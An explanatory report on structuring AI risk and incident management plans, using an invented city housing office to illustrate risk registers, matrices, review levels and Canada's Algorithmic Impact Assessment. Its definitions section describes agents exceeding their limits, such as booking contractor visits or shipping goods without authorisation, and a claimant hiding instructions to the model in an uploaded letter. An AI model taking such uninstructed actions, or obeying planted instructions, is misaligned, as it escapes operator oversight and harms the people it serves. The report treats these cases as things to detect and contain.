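# Internal AI risk and incident management plans: how they are structured, reviewed and kept quick to act on

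## What an AI risk and incident management plan is

An AI risk and incident management plan sets out in writing how an organisation will look for ways an AI system could cause harm before anyone relies on it, and how the organisation will respond when the system causes harm or comes close. Such plans are written by companies and public bodies that use AI (deployers) and by the companies that build the models (developers).

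The discussion below uses one invented example throughout. A city housing office uses an AI system, built on a model the office bought from a developer, to decide 2,000 routine rent-support claims a day. Before launch, its staff need to know whether the system misreads the payslips of people with two jobs. They also need to decide who may switch it off on a Friday evening, and what happens to Monday's claims if someone does.

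### Risks, incidents and near misses

A risk is a harm that might happen, and risk managers judge it by how likely and how bad it would be. An AI incident here means an event in which an AI system's behaviour, failure or misuse causes harm.

Some guides also count events that caused no harm. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), written for the technology investor In-Q-Tel, includes potential harm as well as actual harm. The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, sets the threshold at unexpected behaviour that departs from ethical or safety standards by more than society or the organisation will tolerate, whether or not it has hurt anyone. A wide definition makes staff open the full incident process for events that did no damage, but they may discard warnings if the definition is narrow. A plan can avoid most of this problem by having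 a separate category for near misses, which are events that caused no incident but could foreseeably have done so. The office can then record and learn from them without alerting the director.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* gives official US definitions of "near miss" and a newer term, "control incident". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it in October 2026. The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI. Their ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable AI agents. An agent is a system that can act on its own, through software tools, in pursuit of a goal.

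In a control incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator set to define the task or keep humans in oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an outsider plants a hidden instruction in a document and the agent follows it, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and it does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. A control incident need not damage an outside party, so it can occur without being an AI incident in the sense above. A control near-miss is an occurrence that stopped short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The same test defines near-misses for AI incidents in general.

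Both terms differ from the older term "cybersecurity incident", which US law defines as an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that breaks or threatens to break law or security policy. According to NIST, NSA and CISA, the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. The housing office could face any of these incidents, and one event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without instruction. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment has caused a control incident without any hacking.

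| Event at the housing office | AI incident? | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an update, the system misreads a payslip format and refuses valid claims | Yes | No | No |
| A claimant hides instructions to the model in an uploaded letter, and the system pays a claim it should have refused | Yes | No, because an adversary directed the action | Yes |
| An agent with orders only to assess claims starts booking repair visits with contractors | Only if someone suffers harm | Yes | Only if it also broke security rules or endangered data |
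| Staff catch the payslip fault in a test an hour before the update goes live | No, a near miss | No | No |

### Two halves of one plan

The risk half of the plan covers the time before the system is used. Staff write a risk register that lists what could go wrong, with a rating, a responsible person and a decision on what to do for each item. They also decide how much checking the system needs before launch. The incident half sets out who notices when something goes wrong, who may stop the system, whom the office must tell and how service resumes. Much of it consists of playbooks, each of which gives written steps for one type of incident.

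*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the standard American guidance on computer-security incidents, makes the same division. It sorts the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect are preparation, which an organisation does all the time, while Detect, Respond and Recover are the response itself. A category named Improvement sits between the two groups and carries lessons from each function to all the others.

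The office can use the risk register to decide which playbooks it needs. If staff rate wrongful refusal of rent support as a serious risk, they need a way to notice it, steps for dealing with it and a named person who can pause decisions. The ratings also help during an incident. Nelson and colleagues point out that a standard method of rating risks helps staff decide when to escalate and lets them compare the estimated impact with the actual impact.

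Incidents feed back into the risk half of the plan through that comparison. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, ends its response process with a review whose lessons go into the risk registers and the playbooks. Suppose the housing office had rated wrongful refusal "unlikely" and it then happens twice in a year. The rating was wrong, and perhaps so was the light review based on it. If separate teams keep the two halves and neither reads the other's documents, the office will correct the playbook and leave the register as it was.

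### Where the practice comes from

Most of the incident management part of these plans comes from computer security. NIST published its first guidance in 1991, Special Publication 800-61 in 2004, and the second and third revisions of that publication in 2012 and 2025, according to Nelson (2026) in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. The 2004 guide helped organisations set up an incident response function they did not yet have. By 2012 the model was a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, which led back to preparation.

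That circle suited a time when, as Nelson and colleagues recall, incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and responders usually finished within a day or two. A separate team could handle each incident and review it afterwards. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the 2025 revision spreads incident response across the whole organisation and advises staff to share lessons as soon as they find them, often well before recovery ends. It also drops most of the step-by-step instructions of earlier editions because such details change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for a single static publication to cover, a problem that internal plans also face on a smaller scale.

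The closest precedent for the risk half of the plan is in banking. Banks have long used statistical models to estimate losses and value assets, and in 2011 the US Federal Reserve issued guidance on controlling them. In April 2026, it and two other regulators replaced that guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). Several of its ideas carry over easily to a housing office. A bank keeps an inventory of its models and validates them, generally before first use, by checking whether they perform as expected and where their limits lie. If it urgently needs a model sooner, it limits what the model may do or monitors it more closely. It gives more scrutiny to models that matter more. It arranges "effective challenge", which is criticism by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get them fixed. The regulators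 also warn that even a sound, accurate model can carry high risk if people misuse it.

This guidance has a large gap as a template for current AI because it excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider novel and fast-changing. They ask only that each bank's general risk practices guide the controls on such tools. The guidance is also not binding.

The third source is safety engineering, which studies accidents in fields such as aviation. Its influence on AI plans is harder to document. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Turri (2026) presents aviation's reporting system as a model AI could borrow. The aviation industry systematically collects, investigates and shares incident reports, which cover the whole journey from loading to disembarkation, and staff can report anonymously. Turri's description of this as something AI could borrow suggests that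 AI has yet to adopt much of it.

### Why a security plan is not enough on its own

A security incident plan with an added paragraph on AI is not enough, because such a plan assumes an intruder and most recorded AI failures had none. Brennen reports a 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, of which 95% involved no attacker. The sample came from public media, which would miss attacks that victims kept quiet, and it predates the spread of chatbots and agents, so the share today could be quite different. Even if it were much lower, a plan for attacks alone would be inadequate.

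*AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), therefore divides incidents into those where an adversary compromises the AI system and those where the system's misuse or malfunction causes harm. The payslip fault belongs to the second category. No one has stolen or altered any data and the service is running normally, so a security team's usual monitoring would not detect the refusals. According to guidance from Microsoft's security division, when a classification scheme has no place for such harms, staff file them under "other" and the signal is lost. Even specialist guidance leans towards attacks. CoSAI lists drift (a model's loss of accuracy as the world changes) and bias among the types of AI incident, but all six playbooks in its sample library deal with attacks.

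Variation between runs also makes repairs hard to verify. With ordinary software, Microsoft explains, responders replay the input that caused the failure, find and patch the defect, then replay the input to show that the failure has gone. But a generative model may answer the same prompt differently the next time. Suppose a fault appears at random in one run out of 500, which at the housing office means about four wrong decisions a day. If staff rerun the system 100 times without fixing anything, there is about an 82% chance (0.998 to the power of 100) that they will see no error. They need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. One clean test therefore proves little, so the plan has to provide for a period of monitoring after any repair.

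Finding the cause of an AI incident can also take weeks in some cases, according to Brennen. Turri lists some of the reasons: behaviour depends on the particular data and setting, faults can enter with any data update or retraining (or with the response to an earlier incident), and nobody can yet reliably read a model's reasons from its outputs. Recovery from ordinary cyberattacks also takes weeks or months, but here the suspect component is the one making the decisions. The housing office's system would decide 30,000 claims in three working weeks. Brennen says every AI system therefore needs a short-term containment plan before deployment that states what to do with the system while the cause remains unknown.

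The deployer may never find the cause. A bank that buys a model may not receive the code, data or methods behind it, as the Federal Reserve acknowledges, and a housing office has less bargaining power than a bank. The AI Safety Institute gives an invented example in which a company's AI agent ships goods in the middle of the night without authorisation. The developer says the model is normal, the firm that supplied the service says the command was unexpected, and the company, left without an explanation, scales back its use of AI. A deployer in this position cannot repair the model, so its plan has to rely on switching off a feature, going back to an earlier version if the supplier offers one, or handing the work to people.

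AI incident management doesn't need a wholly separate discipline. Microsoft hold that most fundamentals of incident response also apply to AI, including clear command, stopping the harm before the investigation is complete, and a culture in which nobody is punished for raising a false alarm. The AI Safety Institute likewise offer their framework as an extension of existing practice. NIST was undecided in May 2026, when Raunak and Cihon asked a workshop whether the existing guidance was sufficient. By November, NIST's bulletin on the workshop's findings, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), listed an update of SP 800-61 and possible new resources for model developers as future work. The sensible course for a deployer is to keep the security plan's chain of command and add the procedures it lacks for handling harms that involve no intruder, containing incidents before their cause is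 known, and getting missing information from the supplier.

### Six moments on an incident's timeline

Every incident can be laid out along six moments.

1. **Occurrence:** the system first causes harm, whether or not anyone knows.
2. **Detection:** someone in the organisation learns that something is wrong.
3. **Decision:** a person with the authority to act chooses what to do.
4. **Containment:** the action takes effect and the harm stops spreading.
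5. **Notification:** the organisation tells affected people and, where the law requires it, the authorities.
6. **Revision of the plan:** staff change the register, the playbooks or the safeguards in light of what happened.

The usual life cycles have no separate stage for the decision, and time is easily lost there. Suppose the faulty update goes live on Monday morning and the housing office wrongly refuses 60 claims a day. An advice charity telephones first thing on Thursday, after 180 wrong refusals. The duty officer believes the charity but has no authority to pause the system, and the manager who does is away until Friday morning, when the total reaches 240. Staff take until midday to move the claims to human caseworkers, by which time there have been 270 wrong refusals, a third of them since the charity called. Better monitoring would have caught the fault sooner but would not have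 shortened the wait for someone with authority to act. *AI incident response plans*, from the professional association IAPP, includes who can make the "no-go" decision to pause or stop operations among the questions staff should be able to answer today.

Notification follows a different timetable from the other moments. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, distinguishes response from reporting. Response happens in real time and aims to contain and repair the damage, while reporting means formally notifying an authority within a set period. The Forum warns against assuming that a duty to report incidents will make a company able to respond to them. The order of the last four moments can also vary. A legal deadline can arrive before containment is complete, and a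 lesson that would protect another system should go into the plan the same day. A near miss may need no containment, but someone still has to detect it, decide what it means and revise the plan.

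## Identifying and assessing the risks of an AI application

Trials suggest that the housing office's system will get about 1% of its 2,000 daily claims wrong, or 20 a day. The supplier updates the underlying model about four times a year, and staff think a bad update could raise the error rate to 4%, or 80 wrong decisions a day. Staff want both problems in the risk register before launch, along with any others they have not thought of.

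Staff list every AI system in use, describe each system's purpose and the people it affects, and look for ways it could fail or be misused. They then rate each risk, decide how to treat it, record the residual risk (what remains once safeguards are in place), name an owner, and state which events would reopen the assessment.

### The main guides

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary American framework that divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST is now revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, so some of the wording an organisation copies from the framework into its own policy is likely to go out of date.

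ISO/IEC 42001, from the two main international standards bodies, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and an organisation can seek certification against it. The 2023 text is still current. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces it unchanged, and BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), the European and UK edition, changes none of its requirements. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people and society. ISO/IEC published the first edition, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), in May 2025.

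The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) is the newest of the guides and came out in September for public sector teams. It includes a long list of questions, a workbook and ready-made numerical scales, so it is the easiest guide for a housing office to start with.

### Listing the systems

An AI inventory is a structured record of the AI systems an organisation uses. According to NIST's *Govern*, a chapter of the playbook that accompanies the framework, it may hold documentation, incident response plans, links to code and the names of people to contact. A good inventory lets staff quickly find out when a model was last refreshed, or how many people the organisation's models affect. NIST advises making a specific person or team responsible for the inventory and prefers a complete one, since a partial one may be less valuable. At a minimum, the inventory covers high-risk systems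 and those used in high-stakes settings.

The other guides are weaker on this step. ISO/IEC 42001 has no control that requires a list of every AI system. The closest one requires an organisation to document the resources each system depends on, such as data, tools and skilled people. The UK Government encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks, but such a log will not include a system whose risks nobody has assessed. It mentions an inventory only as one suggested treatment for poor transparency.

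Suppose the housing office finds three AI systems. One decides claims, one answers questions on the website, and one transcribes caseworkers' calls with tenants. The transcription tool arrived as a new feature in an ordinary software upgrade. Nobody chose it or thought of it as an AI purchase, so a hasty list would miss it. The three systems don't need equally deep checks, and review levels set the depth for each, but staff can only choose a level for a system they know about.

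### Purpose, people and possible failures

For each system, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) recommends identifying the intended purpose, the users, the laws that apply, the setting, the possible good and bad effects, and the assumptions behind these. Systems often affect people who don't use them. At the housing office, these people include claimants, the rest of their households and landlords waiting for rent.

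The guides differ on whose losses count as a risk. The UK Government defines a risk as a potential future event that affects "your objectives", meaning the organisation's. A wrongful refusal of rent support can look harmless by that definition, because it saves the office money until someone appeals. The toolkit makes up for much of this by including questions about fairness and redress and a separate impact scale for citizens. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation must assess consequences for itself, individuals and societies, and must also carry out an impact assessment covering only individuals, groups and societies. Under the standard's guidance, assessors should consider whether a system affects people's legal position or life opportunities, as a system that decides rent support does.

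The UK Government suggests that a team with mixed expertise look for possible failures in nine categories of risk: financial, legal, transparency, fairness, accountability, redress, technical robustness, security, and harm to people or the environment. The categories work best as prompts. "Technical robustness" might prompt the team to consider blurred photographs of payslips, and "redress" to consider claimants who cannot read the refusal letter and so never appeal. NIST adds outside sources, including public incident reports, experience with similar systems and feedback from people who did not build or deploy the system. The local advice charity probably knows which claimants have trouble with payslips, so the office can ask it before launch.

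Staff should also consider misuse by ordinary users. ISO/IEC's final draft (January 2025) of the impact assessment standard defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that the developer or provider did not intend but that results from readily predictable behaviour by intended users. For example, caseworkers might start asking the claims system for advice on eviction law. Some organisational risks develop more slowly. UK Government's *A human-centred approach to scaling and de-risking AI tools* comes with a "Hidden Risks Register" for cultural and human factors, and the toolkit's list of impacts includes the loss of human skills and the difficulty of returning to manual work. The office should take this risk seriously because it plans to hand claims to caseworkers if the system is faulty.

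The wording of an entry matters more than its category. If an entry just reads "model error", nobody can estimate its likelihood or recognise it when it happens. An entry such as "A supplier's update makes the system misread payslips from people with two jobs and refuse valid claims" gives staff something to test for.

### Rating by likelihood and severity

Organisations usually rate a risk by multiplying how likely the harm is by how bad it would be. If a failure has a 10% chance of happening in a year and would cost £50,000, the expected loss is £5,000 a year. NIST's playbook describes this method as typical but allows others, from red, amber and green labels to simulations. ISO/IEC 42001 requires criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, and a process that gives consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated, but it doesn't prescribe a formula.

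The UK Government's method is to score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. These are its bands for likelihood and for two of its many impacts:

| Score | Likelihood | Financial loss | Delay in access to the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Under £10,000 | Under 1 hour |
| 2 | 5–20% | £10,000–£50,000 | 1–4 hours |
| 3 | 20–50% | £50,000–£200,000 | 4–8 hours |
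| 4 | 50–80% | £200,000–£1 million | 8–24 hours |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over £1 million | Over 24 hours |

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other. The likelihood bands have no time period, so the office has to set one, or staff who agree on the facts may score the same risk differently. For example, if each update has a 10% chance of being faulty, someone who considers only the next update will score the likelihood 2. A colleague who considers the whole year, with four updates, will calculate a 34% chance of at least one faulty update (1 − 0.9⁴) and score it 3.

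### What a matrix can get wrong

The best-known critique of this method comes from Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, who studied the mathematics of such grids. A matrix can give a smaller risk a higher rating than a larger one, and the UK bands show how:

- **Risk A** has a 55% chance of a £60,000 loss. It scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact, a total of 12. The expected loss is £33,000.
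- **Risk B** has a 15% chance of a £3 million loss. It scores 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact, a total of 10. The expected loss is £450,000.

Staff who work down the list by score will deal with A first, although B's expected loss is almost 14 times as large. The ranking is wrong because the scores rise in equal steps while the losses do not. An impact score of 5 is less than twice a score of 3, but in this example it represents a loss 50 times as large.

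Coarse bands also hide differences between risks that share a cell. A 6% chance of losing £1.1 million and a 19% chance of losing £20 million both score 10, although the expected losses are £66,000 and £3.8 million. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. When frequent harms tend to be small and rare harms large, a matrix can lead to decisions worse than random ones. Many AI risk registers probably fit this pattern, with frequent small errors and rare disasters.

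Another problem for the housing office is that its main risk already has the maximum score. Some wrong refusals are certain to happen, so likelihood scores 5. If correcting one takes two days, the claimant's delay is over 24 hours, so impact also scores 5. The combined score is 25 whether the system makes 20 errors a day or 80, so a register that held only the score would not show a fourfold rise in errors.

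### Ranges and scenarios

The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* says a matrix quickly shows senior managers the most significant issues without swamping them with detail about minor ones. That helps an office with 40 entries to review in one afternoon, but only if the top entries really are the most serious, which Cox disputes. In online experiments with 2,699 people, *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) found that matrices did not always communicate risks better than plain text. Readers did better with labels that rose by multiples when the underlying scale did too.

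Staff can correct some of the ranking errors by replacing each score with a typical value from its band. Risk A then becomes 65% of £125,000, or about £81,000, and risk B becomes 12.5% of at least £1 million, or at least £125,000, so B correctly ranks above A. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) goes further and argues for replacing the scores with value ranges and probability distributions.

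A scenario-based estimate is a practical way to do this. Staff write down the chain of events that leads to harm and estimate a range for each step. For the faulty update, suppose they estimate that there is a 10–40% chance one gets through in a year, that it would cause 60 extra wrong refusals a day, and that someone would stop it within 1 to 10 working days. Between 60 and 600 people would then wrongly lose support if it happened. Multiplying by the 10–40% chance gives an expected 6 to 240 people a year.

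That range is very wide, but it is more useful than a score of 10 or 15. Most of the width comes from the time taken to stop the fault, which varies tenfold, while the likelihood varies only fourfold. The office should therefore focus on noticing the fault sooner. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues for quantifying risks partly because numbers help identify the steps where safeguards matter most. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), numbers also make the sources of disagreement easier to find. Two managers who argue over "medium" or "high" may discover that they only disagree about how fast the charity would ring.

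Numerical risk estimates and scenarios are more useful when they are developed together. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, criticises the common practice of producing them separately. Teams then measure whatever they have data for, and their scenarios give decision-makers no probabilities to work with. These papers are mostly about the most capable models, but a housing office can use a spreadsheet to develop its scenarios and estimates together.

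An estimate still depends on its assumptions, and some harms are hard to quantify. A count of wrong decisions doesn't show that the faulty update's errors would occur together and all affect people with two jobs. The update is estimated to cause 240 wrong decisions at most, while the ordinary 1% error rate causes about 5,000 in a year of 250 working days. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that discrimination and human-rights harms are difficult to express as clear estimates, and warns against settling too early on simplified scores. The office can use the matrix for a first sort, write ranges for the serious entries, and describe in words who would be harmed.

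### Treatment, residual risk and ownership

NIST and the UK Government offer the same four ways to treat a risk, under slightly different names. The office can avoid a risk by letting the system approve claims but sending every possible refusal to a caseworker. It can limit the risk by testing updates before they go live, or transfer part of it through a contract that makes the supplier pay for corrections. It can also accept the risk and do nothing more.

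Risk transfer deserves suspicion because it usually shifts the cost without reducing the harm. One of the UK Government's examples is telling end users that they rely on the system's outputs at their own risk. That may be fair to an analyst who chose the tool, but it is less fair to a tenant who did not choose to have an AI system decide the claim. The toolkit is more helpful in describing a clear response plan as an important and often overlooked treatment, since a quick response can greatly reduce the harm.

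Someone then has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Under ISO/IEC 42001, designated managers must approve both the treatment plan and the residual risks. The organisation must also compare its safeguards with the standard's list and justify what it includes and leaves out. NIST wants documentation of the residual risks to end users and to organisations that acquire the system, so the housing office has good reason to ask its supplier for it. The UK Government relies more on "risk appetite", a statement of how much risk the organisation will take, ideally signed off by the departmental board.

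The toolkit describes redress risk as the risk that people cannot contest a decision, but its sample risk appetite scale measures the chance that they will contest it. An office could therefore appear safer by making appeals harder. The toolkit tells departments to adapt or replace its examples, and the housing office should replace this one.

Each entry also needs an owner with enough authority to get the treatment done, and a list of events that should trigger a reassessment. ISO/IEC 42001 calls for reassessment at planned intervals and whenever significant changes are proposed or occur. ISO/IEC's final draft lists the kinds of change to watch for, including new uses, new data, changes in performance and new laws, and advises reassessing before the change takes effect.

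### Three register entries

All three entries concern the claims system. Scores use the UK bands over one year, and the estimates are the staff's own.

| | 1. Ordinary errors | 2. Faulty supplier update | 3. Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What could go wrong** | The system misjudges valid or invalid claims in normal running | An update makes the system misread payslips and refuse valid claims | A claimant hides instructions to the model in an uploaded letter and obtains money wrongly |
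| **People affected** | All claimants, their households and landlords | Mainly people with two jobs | Taxpayers, and honest claimants if checks slow payments |
| **Rating before treatment** | 5 × 5 = 25; about 20 wrong decisions a day | 2 or 3 × 5 = 10–15; 10–40% chance a year, then 60 extra wrong refusals a day | 3 × 1 or 2 = 3–6; 20–50% chance a year of losing £5,000–£40,000 |
| **Treatment** | Limit: every refusal letter offers a caseworker's recheck within two working days | Limit: staff test each update on 1,000 past claims, including many from people with two jobs | Limit: a caseworker approves large payments and any payment to a new bank account |
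| **Residual risk** | About 10 wrong decisions a day that nobody corrects; score still 25 | 2.5–10% chance a year, if tests catch three faults in four; same daily harm; score 5–10 | Small payments below the approval limit; up to £5,000 a year; score 3 |
| **Owner** | Claims manager | Digital services manager | Security manager |
| **Who accepted the residual risk** | Director of housing, for three months | Director of housing | Head of finance |
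| **What reopens the entry** | Error rate above 1.5%, a change in the benefit rules, or the three-month date | Notice of any update, a faulty update at another customer, or a new payslip format | A confirmed case here or elsewhere, or a new type of upload |

In the first entry, the recheck halves the number of uncorrected errors but doesn't change the score, so the office needs the estimate as well. The director has accepted the remaining 10 errors a day for only three months because that figure is a guess, and staff will have real data by then.

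### How a register goes wrong

AI systems missing from the inventory are the hardest failure to spot, because a missing entry can be mistaken for the absence of risk. The call-transcription feature at the housing office could send tenants' private details to an outside company for a year without anyone rating that risk. A yearly staff survey won't catch it if staff don't think of the feature as AI. Whoever keeps the inventory should also see purchase records and notices of software upgrades.

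Other entries list an owner who cannot act on the risk. Some name a department, such as "IT", so no particular person is responsible. Others name a manager who left in March and cannot order a test in June. NIST warns that unclear responsibilities and chains of command limit how well risk management works. An owner without a budget can do little more. If the digital services manager cannot delay an update that fails its test, the test protects nobody, and the entry should belong to someone who can.

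Ratings also go out of date without anyone making a mistake. If the supplier moves from four updates a year to one a month, and each still has a 10% chance of being faulty before testing, the chance of at least one faulty update in a year rises from 34% to 72%. The likelihood score rises from 3 to 4, although nothing has changed at the housing office. Treatments can go out of date too. An update can pass a test on 1,000 old claims and still misread new payslips because employers have changed the layout. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to verify that treatments work and to revise those that don't.

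## Deciding how deeply to review each application

A risk register deals with one system at a time, but many organisations have more systems than they can examine closely. Suppose the city that runs the housing office has 200 AI applications, from the claims system to a tool that tidies up meeting notes. If reviewers spend 40 hours on each, the work takes 8,000 hours, or a year for five people working 1,600 hours each. If they instead spend one hour on each of 150 applications, 10 hours on each of 40, and 80 hours on each of the 10 most sensitive, the total is 1,350 hours. One person could do that in a year, and the most sensitive applications would get twice as much time as under the equal split.

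An application's review level is how thoroughly it must be checked, based on how sensitive it is. Most of the saving comes from keeping few applications in the top level. If 100 of the 200 applications needed 80 hours each, they alone would use up the 8,000 hours. The saving also depends on staff sorting the applications correctly, because a one-hour review is too short to find much wrong with a system that needed 80 hours.

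### What raises the level

The depth of review usually depends most on how an application could affect people's rights or safety. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) lists three triggers for the company's Sensitive Use review: a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, significant physical or psychological injury, and the potential to restrict human rights. Any one of these is enough, whether it could result from intended use or foreseeable misuse. The housing office's claims system meets the first because its decisions determine whether people can pay their rent.

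The depth of review should also depend on how easily a mistake can be reversed. The office can repay a claimant it wrongly refused, but it can't easily give a flat back to a family that has lost it. Even a reversible harm may last if nobody notices it for months, so reviewers need to ask how long a mistake would go uncorrected.

Total harm scales with the number of people an application reaches. With its 1% error rate, the claims system makes about 20 wrong decisions a day, while a system handling 20 claims a week would make about ten a year at the same rate. Sensitive data adds a separate risk, because a leak of medical letters or bank statements hurts people even if every decision was right.

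Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a person checking first. Canada's rules for federal departments don't allow a system to be put in the lowest level just because a person makes the decision. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers even a tool that only gives an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation during the decision process. This is sensible because a busy officer may follow the recommendation nearly every time.

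Vulnerable users are people who would be hurt more by a mistake or would find it harder to contest. The Canadian questionnaire includes questions about disadvantaged groups and people with disabilities. At the housing office, a claimant who is already behind with the rent may not be able to wait two days for a correction, even though a claimant with savings could.

### Adding up scores or taking the worst factor

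Staff can score an application on each of these criteria, then set its review level by either the total or the single worst score. The table compares the two methods for the housing office's three systems and a fourth it might buy, a tool that recommends which tenants in arrears to take to court. That tool would handle about 40 cases a year, and an officer would decide each one. The scores are invented and run from 0 to 3.

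| | Claims system | Website questions | Call transcription | Court referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on rights or safety | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Difficulty of reversing harm | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| People reached | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sensitive data | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Autonomy | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Vulnerable users | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | 17 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Level by total (7–12 standard, 13–18 full) | Full | Standard | Standard | Standard |
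| Level by worst factor (2 standard, 3 full) | Full | Full | Standard | Full |
| Level by the combined rule below | Full | Standard | Standard | Full |

Adding the scores ranks the website tool above the tool that could cause people to lose their homes, because low scores for reach and autonomy offset the highest possible scores for effect and reversibility. The main objection to adding scores is that a system can be dangerous in one respect and harmless in all the others, and still get a moderate total.

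Taking the worst factor corrects that error but puts too many applications in the top level. The website tool gets a full review only because many people use it without a staff member in between. If each of six criteria independently put 10% of applications in the top level, 47% would end up there (1 − 0.9⁶), or about 94 of the city's 200. Reviewing them for 80 hours each would take about 7,500 hours. Real criteria overlap, so the share would be lower, but the rule saves time only if a top score is hard to get.

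A combined rule sets the starting level of review from the higher of two scores, the one for effect on rights or safety and the one for sensitive data, because either factor can cause serious harm alone. A score of 0 or 1 means a light review, 2 a standard review and 3 a full review. The other four criteria mainly make an existing harm worse, so a score of 3 on any of them raises the review by one level. Under this rule, the website tool moves from light to standard review, and the court referral tool gets the full review it needs. The total score still helps decide which full reviews to do first.

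### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada has the best-documented scheme of the additive kind. Its federal departments must complete an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people or businesses. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) lists the employment and transport agencies, the veterans' department and the national police among the questionnaire's users. The government amended the underlying directive and updated the questionnaire in June 2025 (Government of Canada, *Progress on AI in government*).

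The current version has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, with more points for answers that indicate more risk. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* divides the total by 169 and assigns one of four levels:

- Level I, little or no impact: 0–25%
- Level II, moderate impact: 26–50%
- Level III, high impact: 51–75%
- Level IV, very high impact: 76–100%

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation: safeguards already in place or planned, such as consultation, data quality checks, audit trails, routes of appeal and privacy protection. A project has 15% deducted from its risk score only if it earns at least 80% of those points (62 or more).

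The deduction can lower a project's level. For example, a project with 90 risk points has 53% of the maximum, which is level III, but the deduction brings it down to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is level II. This gives departments a reason to build safeguards early. But it also lets good records and consultation offset points for serious effects on people, even though those effects would be just as bad if the safeguards failed. Safeguards that a team adds after the assessment, including any that the level requires, can lower the level only if the team completes a new assessment.

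The weights also produce some odd results. Questions about data carry up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for impact on people. A system with the maximum scores for project risks (22), type of decision (8) and impact (52) would have only 82 points, or 49%, if it scored nothing for the system, the algorithm and the data. That would put it in level II. This is unlikely, since systems with serious effects on people generally use personal data, but it is the same weakness as in the court referral example.

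Teams completing the questionnaire must choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is prudent for mitigation questions, because an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but on risk questions it makes a system look safer when the team knows less about it. A deployer that buys its model from a supplier will have many unknowns, so an office that borrows the questionnaire should give unknown answers to risk questions the highest score until someone finds out.

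### Scoring the housing office

The Canadian rules don't bind a city housing office, but the questionnaire is free to reuse. The scores below are illustrative, but they stay within the real maximum for each area. The online form calculates actual scores from the answers.

| Area | Questions | Maximum | Claims system | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13 | Many claimants are poor or disabled, and some people will try to cheat |
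| System | 9 | 17 | 11 | An outside supplier built the model |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 11 | Staff cannot fully explain how it reaches a result |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 6 | It grants or refuses a benefit |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 28 | It affects income and housing, though staff can reverse most refusals within days |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33 | It reads payslips, bank details and personal letters |
| **Total** | **65** | **169** | **102** | |

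A score of 102 is 60% of the maximum, which puts the system in level III. If the office also earns 64 mitigation points, enough for the deduction, the score falls to 86.7, or 51%, and the system barely stays in level III. With a raw score of 99, the deduction would have lowered the result to 49.8%, which is in level II.

Those three points matter because, in level III, a human must make the final decision. Spending five minutes on each of 2,000 claims a day would take about 167 hours, or 22 caseworkers working seven and a half hours each. The office bought the system to avoid that work. A team could find three points without lying, for example by calling an impact "moderate" or leaving a question about the supplier's data as unknown.

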